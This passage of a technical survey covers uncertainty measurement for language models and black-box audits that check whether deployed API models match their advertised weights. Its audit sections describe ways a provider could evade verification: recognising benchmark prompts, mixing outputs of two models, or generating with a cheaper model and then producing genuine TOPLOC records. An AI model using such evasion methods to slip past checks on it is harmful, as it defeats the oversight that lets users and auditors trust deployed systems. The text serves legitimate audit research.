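Later tests found faults in the tools that judge whether answers mean the same thing. Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, tested these tools on sets of 1,000 pairs of answers. Entailment models gave an average similarity of only 0.29 to pairs of correct answers that differed greatly in length. General-purpose sentence encoders made the opposite error, giving 0.91 to a correct answer and a copy with the key fact changed. A language model's hidden states did little better, giving 0.87 to contradictory sentences with the same ending, such as "Paris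 is the capital" and "Madrid is the capital". Hoche and colleagues trained an encoder specifically to compare answers to a given question, which raised the average AUC for detecting errors from 0.68, for the best existing method, to 0.76.

The encoder problem may also affect the sentence scores in *Thought Anchors*. If a replacement changes "20 bits" to "19 bits", an encoder may give the two sentences nearly identical embeddings, causing the filter to discard the replacement even though the change is decisive. This would especially affect calculations, so their low scores could be partly due to the filter.

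No rule is best for every kind of output. On two sets of short factual questions, *Anchor and Check* (2026) found that replacing exact matching with entailment lowered the AUC of every agreement-based method by 1.1 to 2.6 points, but hardly changed how the methods compared. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling* (Ye, Aichberger and colleagues, 2026) studied models that write commands for other software. Entailment worked badly there, and the best method grouped commands by their parsed structure, which ignores differences such as extra spaces. Even for ordinary sentences, a language model's entailment judgments agreed with a human rater's groupings on only 80 to 84 percent of pairs in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025).

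### Small samples

Resampling can miss rare outcomes, as can the sampled continuations in the map tests. Ten samples will miss an answer that has a 5 percent probability about 60 percent of the time. Missing answers make a model look more consistent than it is, and *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026), a survey of uncertainty methods, notes that common estimates of semantic entropy are too low.

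Small samples can also make an answer distribution appear to change when it hasn't. Gonzàlez i Català and colleagues tracked how the answer distributions of 16 models changed during reasoning, using 16 continuations at each checkpoint. One of their measures counts how often the leading answer changes. If a model stayed evenly split between two answers, sampling noise alone would change the leader between 64 percent of neighboring checkpoints, counting ties as a separate outcome. Some of the variation they found between individual chains may therefore be noise.

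The samples also have to use the same settings as the run they are meant to describe. In *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026), a small Qwen model answered "D" with a token entropy of 0.000 bits, so "D" had almost all the probability, but five samples gave D, A, B, D and C. Those answers would be extremely unlikely if the samples came from the same distribution as the first answer, so they probably used a higher temperature or a different prompt.

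### Different routes to the same answer

Reasoning can differ even when the final answers match exactly. Gonzàlez i Català and colleagues divided correct chains by how they reached the answer. The right answer led from start to finish in some chains, while in others it started behind and took the lead later, or lost the lead and regained it. Models with similar accuracy had noticeably different mixtures of these patterns.

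Wrong answers can also have different histories. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, resampled incorrect chains from Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on hard mathematics problems. They sorted the chains into three groups:

- The model had almost no chance of success even at the start.
- The model could have succeeded until one step ruined the chain.
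- The model could still have succeeded from every point they checked.

The first group was the largest for both models. The labels are approximate because the researchers often used only eight continuations per point. If the model still had a 20 percent chance of success, all eight would fail 17 percent of the time. To reduce such errors, they counted a chain as ruined only if continuations from the later points they checked also almost always failed.

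### Combining resampling with hidden states

Resampling measures how text affects later text, so it gives no direct information about hidden states. In principle, the hidden states at the cut determine the distribution of continuations, because the model computes each continuation from them. The practical question is whether a simple probe can read that distribution from a single state.

In *Are language models aware of the road not taken?* (2025), Zur, Geiger and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.2-3B. They built on *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024), which resampled at every token of a text and found single tokens that sharply changed the outcome. Zur and colleagues estimated the answer distribution at each token of ten chains, then trained linear probes to predict it from the hidden state there. The probes' predictions had an average KL divergence of 0.11 nats from the resampled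 distributions, compared with 0.85 for always predicting the most common answer.

Some of this information is in the text, so the researchers gave the same text to Gemma-2-2B and trained probes on its hidden states, which reached 0.19 nats. Llama's states may therefore contain information about its own future answers that another model can't get from the text, but Gemma is also smaller and may represent the text less well. The held-out test tokens also came from the same chains as the training tokens. Because nearby tokens often have similar answer distributions, a probe could do well by detecting a token's position in the chain.

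They also tried to change the answer by adding a vector to the hidden states. In their main example, this worked fairly well until the model wrote the word "loss", which nearly settled the answer, and almost never worked after that. If two runs give the same answer but only one has reached such a point, they may respond very differently to the same change in their hidden states.

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, looked for the same kind of point by forcing the model to answer after every sentence. The probability of the answer often jumped at a single sentence, on average around the middle of the chain. A probe on gpt-oss-20b's hidden states located this jump to within two sentences in 92 percent of chains from a mathematics benchmark. The researchers conclude that the text after the jump has little or no influence on the answer. However, changing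 half the numbers in that text altered the answer 28 percent of the time. The study also included only chains in which reasoning greatly increased the model's confidence in the correct answer, so the pattern may be less common in other chains.

Subhnil and colleagues' results are less encouraging for probes. A probe trained to predict whether a chain's answer was correct had an AUC of 0.81 for both models, but a classifier using only text features, such as sentence length and signs of backtracking, reached 0.77 to 0.78. On the 8-billion-parameter model, the probe rated 81 percent of the chains ruined by one step as probably correct, compared with 47 percent of the chains that could still have succeeded. Another probe used the same layers but was trained on resampling results, and it tended to rank these two groups in the opposite order. A probe's score therefore depends heavily on its training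 and isn't a direct measure of how the chain failed.

Hidden states can still reveal errors that resampling misses. If a model repeats the same misconception every time, its answers agree. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.58 for semantic entropy and 0.77 to 0.92 for probes. The probes had an advantage because they were trained on answers labeled as correct or incorrect.

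Results also depend on the position at which researchers compare hidden states. *Right Makes Might* (2026) sampled ten chains for each of 1,000 mathematics problems from Qwen3-4B and compared the last-layer states of chains for the same problem. Just before the marker that introduces the final answer, pairs of correct chains were more similar than pairs with at least one wrong chain. At the start of the answer, nearly all pairs had a cosine similarity close to 1, whether the chains were right or wrong, so a comparison there would miss most of the differences between them.

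None of these experiments selected pairs of partial chains with nearly the same distribution of answers and then compared their hidden states. Doing so would directly test the weaker, answer-level form of continuation match. The pairs could come from different chains for the same problem. A researcher would need a second set of samples to confirm each match, and would have to measure the states before the model began writing its answer.

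## Audits of deployed models: testing sameness from outside

Resampling also works on a model whose weights and hidden states the researcher can't see. Most people use language models through an API, a service that takes in text and returns the output of a model running on a provider's computers. The provider may have rounded the weights to save money, fine-tuned the model or added a hidden system prompt. Some changes are accidental. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) cites infrastructure bugs at Anthropic in 2025 that affected up to 16 percent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 and went unnoticed for weeks.

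An auditor wants to know whether a service behaves like the advertised model, or as it did last month. Usually the only evidence is the text it returns. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) tested 710 endpoints, each being one model offered by one provider. Only 23 percent returned log-probabilities, and those covered at most 20 tokens. A dishonest provider could also hide a substitution. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) considers providers that recognize benchmark questions and treat them differently, or that randomly mix the outputs of two models.

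### Comparing two sets of completions

Many audits measure accuracy on short questions under greedy decoding. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2025) argues that these audits check only the most likely tokens, while users often sample. It instead draws completions from the API and from a trusted copy of the model, then tests whether both sets could have come from the same distribution.

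For two completions $y$ and $y'$ of the same prompt, let $k(y,y')$ be the number of positions at which they have the same token. If the models differ, completions from the same model should agree at more positions than completions from different models. The test statistic estimates

$$E[k(y_P,y_P')] + E[k(y_Q,y_Q')] - 2\,E[k(y_P,y_Q)]$$

where $P$ and $Q$ are the two models' distributions. To judge whether the result is too large to be chance, the auditor compares it with values from pairs of samples that both come from the trusted copy.

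Writing out the expectations shows what the test compares. If $P_i(v)$ is the probability that token $v$ appears at position $i$, the expression equals

$$\sum_i \sum_v \big(P_i(v) - Q_i(v)\big)^2$$

The distance therefore reflects only how often each token appears at each position, not how tokens at different positions depend on one another. Suppose one source emits two random bits and their exclusive-or, and another emits three random bits. Each bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 in both, so the distance is zero, although the first source can never produce half of the second's texts. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that a zero distance doesn't imply equal distributions. They accept this because tests that compare whole completions need exact repeats, which are rare in small samples.

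With 25 prompts, ten completions per prompt and up to 50 tokens per completion, the test's power (the probability of detecting a real difference) had a median of 77.4 percent across several kinds of rounding and a watermark. Power was much lower for the mildest alteration, a change from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers.

Commercial services often return text without marking the token boundaries, so the auditor has to compare characters instead, which is harder. For Llama-3.1 8B, the power of the character test varied widely:

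| What replaced the model | Power |
|---|---|
| A 4-bit copy | 1.00 |
| The older Llama-3 8B | 0.76 |
| The larger Llama-3.1 70B | 0.75 |
| A watermarked copy | 0.32 |
| An 8-bit copy | 0.07 |

The false alarm rate was 5 percent, so the test hardly did better than chance on the 8-bit copy.

In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints for four Llama models at nine companies. Each audit cost less than a dollar. They flagged an endpoint only if it differed from both the 32-bit and the 16-bit version of the published model. They flagged eleven endpoints: all four of Perplexity's, three of Amazon's, two of Groq's, and one each from Fireworks and Replicate. On one set of prompts, Perplexity's Llama-3 8B was about as far from the published model as GPT-3.5-Turbo was.

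The verdict could depend on the prompts. Fireworks' Llama-3.1 8B passed on Wikipedia continuations but failed on programming problems and general instructions.

### Why passing is weaker evidence than failing

Together AI had disclosed that it used quantization, yet all four of its endpoints passed. (Liang co-founded the company, which according to the paper did not see the results before publication.) The test has low power against 8-bit rounding, so an endpoint could easily pass even if it served an 8-bit copy. A failure is evidence that the output distributions differ, but other prompts or more samples might reveal a difference in an endpoint that passed.

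A later test has the same weakness. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) request one completion per prompt from the API and generate 100 from a trusted copy. They score each completion by how low its tokens rank in the trusted copy's list of likely tokens, then find the percentile of the API completion's score among the other 100. If the models are the same, the percentiles over many prompts should be spread evenly between 0 and 100. The method works with ordinary user questions, which a provider would find harder to recognize as an audit.

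Zhu and colleagues averaged each test's power as the share of requests answered by an altered model rose from 0 to 100 percent. A test that didn't use the data would score about 0.05. Their own test scored 0.39 to 0.64 on 4-bit copies of three models but only 0.049 on 8-bit copies of Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B. The character test scored 0.043 and 0.090 on those 8-bit copies.

An endpoint can also fail a test for a trivial reason. The character test rejected Hugging Face's Mistral-7B endpoint every time because the service left out a space at the start of each answer. After Zhu and colleagues put the space back, the rejection rate fell to 21 percent.

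Passing or failing an audit doesn't settle how the model processes text internally. A missing space can make two identical computations fail, and two networks with different weights can produce the same outputs through different hidden states.

### One model that differs from itself

An audit also has to allow for the same model responding differently to the same prompt. Thinking Machines asked Qwen3-235B to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, generating 1,000 tokens each time. This produced 80 distinct texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 outputs were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

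The cause is rounding combined with server load, which changes the order in which the software adds numbers. For example, $(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20}$ gives 0 on a computer, but $0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20})$ gives 0.1. When a server processes a large batch of requests, each processor core can do a whole sum by itself. With a small batch, some cores would be idle, so the software may split each sum between cores and combine the parts. Repeating the same batch gives exactly the same result, but a user can't control how many other people are sending requests.

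Thinking Machines fixed this by rewriting the routines to add numbers in the same order for every batch size, and all 1,000 completions were then identical. The new routines are slower. In a separate test with Qwen3-8B, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the standard software and 42 seconds with the faster of two fixed versions.

Small differences compound over a long text. If each token independently has a 0.01 probability of differing between two runs, the runs agree on all of the first 100 tokens with probability $0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$, and on all of the first 1,000 with probability of about 0.00004.

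The Feynman texts show that a constant, independent chance of divergence at each token is only an approximation. Since no text appeared more than 78 times, at most about 8 percent of pairs of runs matched over all 1,000 tokens. If the chance were constant, it would have to be at least 0.26 percent per token, and about 23 percent of pairs would have diverged within the first 102 tokens, but none did.

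Flips happen where two tokens are nearly tied. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Reproducibility* that a token's probability varies noticeably between runs when it is between 0.1 and 0.9, and much less when it is close to 0 or 1. Uneven risk can raise or lower the agreement rate. Suppose the flip rate still averages 0.01 over 100 tokens, but all the risk falls on two tokens that each flip half the time. The runs then agree with probability 0.25. If instead half of all prompts never produce a flip and the rest have a flip rate of 0.02 per token, the average agreement is 0.57. Once two runs differ, they are continuing different texts, so later differences are not separate flips.

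### Tracking one token

For endpoints that return log-probabilities, a much cheaper test needs only one token of output. In the 2025 study, Chauvin and colleagues send the prompt "x" repeatedly and average the log-probability of each candidate for the first token. They repeat this later and take the mean absolute difference between the two sets of averages. To see how large a difference noise alone would produce, they shuffle the earlier and later responses together many times and recalculate the difference each time.

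This test had an AUC of 0.915 on 290 altered versions of five open models, including some with only one step of fine-tuning, compared with 0.670 for the test by Gao and colleagues. At GPT-4.1 prices, hourly monitoring would cost $0.14 a year instead of $146. This test was less reliable for LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that changes the weights far less.

One prompt is enough because most alterations change weights that the model uses for every input. An auditor who compares only the first token could miss an alteration that affects only later tokens, just as they would miss the difference between prompts A and C. Chauvin and colleagues give the example of a provider that shortens answers by raising the probability of the end marker.

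The audit monitored 189 endpoints for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them on models with published weights. No provider confirmed a specific change. The test compares an endpoint with its own earlier behavior, so it can't show which version was the advertised one, or distinguish new weights from new hardware. In one case the probabilities stayed the same but were attached to different tokens, probably because of a superficial change in how the provider converted tokens to text.

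The 2026 study by Chauvin and colleagues does without log-probabilities by using prompts whose top two tokens are almost tied. With two candidates and a margin $g$, the leader's probability at temperature $T$ is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-g/T}}$$

At a temperature of 0.01, raising the margin from 0 to 0.02 nats moves this probability from 0.50 to 0.88, a shift large enough to detect with a few samples. Raising prompt A's margin of 0.69 by the same amount has no visible effect because "yes" already has almost all the probability.

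The researchers find such prompts by sending random short inputs three times each at temperature zero and keeping those that produce different first tokens. They found at least one for 78 percent of 131 commercial endpoints. On altered open models, the method reached an AUC of 0.90 at a cost of $2.20 a year for hourly monitoring. The closest competitor that used only output tokens reached 0.88 at $67 a year.

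The researchers also monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and found lasting changes at eight. Together AI's public changelog confirms that one of these changes occurred when the company redirected requests for Mistral-7B to a different model with 14 billion parameters.

This procedure keeps the near ties that a top-1 filter tends to discard. That makes it sensitive, but a change on these prompts is only weak evidence of how often ordinary answers would change.

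### The cost of measuring whole texts

To support a claim that two models are nearly the same, an auditor has to estimate the distance between them and show that it is small. Price, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Total Variation Distance Estimation in Autoregressive Models*, worked out how many queries this takes for texts of $n$ tokens. Each query concerns the next token after one given beginning. Let $K$ be the largest number of tokens that can come next and $\varepsilon$ the acceptable error:

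| What a query returns | Queries needed, up to constant and logarithmic factors | Example: $n=500$, $K=20$, $\varepsilon=0.05$ |
|---|---|---|
| One sampled token | $n^2K/\varepsilon^2$ | 2 billion |
| All next-token probabilities | $n/\varepsilon^2$ | 200,000 |

The gap comes from the effort of finding out how probable a text is. Price and colleagues use the fact that

$$\text{TV}(P,Q) = E\left[\frac{|P(x)-Q(x)|}{P(x)+Q(x)}\right]$$

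when half the texts $x$ come from each model. If the API returns probabilities, the auditor multiplies $n$ of them to get $P(x)$ exactly, does the same for $Q(x)$, and averages the fraction over about $1/\varepsilon^2$ texts. If it returns only samples, the auditor has to estimate each of those probabilities by counting draws. The errors build up over the text, so a longer text needs more draws at every position as well as having more positions.

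Price and colleagues prove that no method with access to probabilities can improve on $n/\varepsilon^2$ by more than a constant factor. For methods with access only to samples, the proven minimum is lower than what their method needs by roughly a factor of $n$, so a more efficient method may exist.

They also compared two widely used serving programs, vLLM and SGLang, running Qwen3-0.6B with the same weights. Over 500 tokens, the total variation was 0.586. Someone who knew both programs' exact probabilities could therefore identify which program generated a single text 79 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by guessing. When they recalculated the probabilities of the same texts with different batch sizes, the estimate fell to 0.363 or 0.423.

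Each program sampled from only its 20 most likely tokens, and about half of the 0.586 came from texts containing a token that one program allowed and the other excluded. The KL divergence is infinite in such cases. A strict continuation match would therefore reject two copies of the same weights, and even a generous tolerance would need to specify the text length, sampling settings and batch size.

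### Checking records of hidden states

If the provider cooperates, an auditor can check hidden states as well as text. In TOPLOC, a method from the company Prime Intellect that Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025) describe in *TOPLOC*, verification has four steps:

1. Every 32 tokens, the provider takes the 128 largest values in the last layer's hidden state and notes their positions.
2. It encodes them as the coefficients of a polynomial, which takes 258 bytes. Storing the hidden states for 32 tokens of Llama-3.1-8B would take 262,000.
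3. The auditor runs the advertised model on the finished text. This can be up to 100 times faster than generating it, because the model can process all the tokens at once.
4. The auditor compares the largest values with the record, allowing for rounding differences.

The method uses large values because rounding affects them least. In tests, it accepted every honest run, including runs on different hardware, and rejected every run with a different model or an added system prompt. It rejected 16-bit runs when the auditor used 32-bit numbers, but accepted 32-bit runs when the auditor used 16-bit numbers. The margin between 8-bit and 16-bit runs was small, and Ong and colleagues expect that distinguishing them reliably may require both sides to use the same hardware and software.

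Agreement on these records is much stronger evidence than agreement on text, because far fewer models would produce the same 128 largest values at the same positions than would write the same sentence. The records cover only the last layer. The auditor infers that the earlier layers matched, since running the advertised weights on the same tokens is the obvious way to produce those values, but a different computation that ended in nearly the same values would also pass the audit.

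A matching record also doesn't prove that the advertised model generated the answer. A provider could write the answer with a cheaper model, run the advertised model once over the finished text, and submit genuine records from that run. Ong and colleagues acknowledge that TOPLOC can't detect this.

*DiFR* (2025) describes separate checks for tokens and hidden states. The token check tests whether the advertised model would have sampled the tokens in the answer, which TOPLOC does not test. In the hidden-state check, the provider and auditor multiply their hidden-state vectors by the same random matrix and compare the much shorter vectors that result. This check gives finer detail, but the provider has to modify its software to save the shortened vectors.
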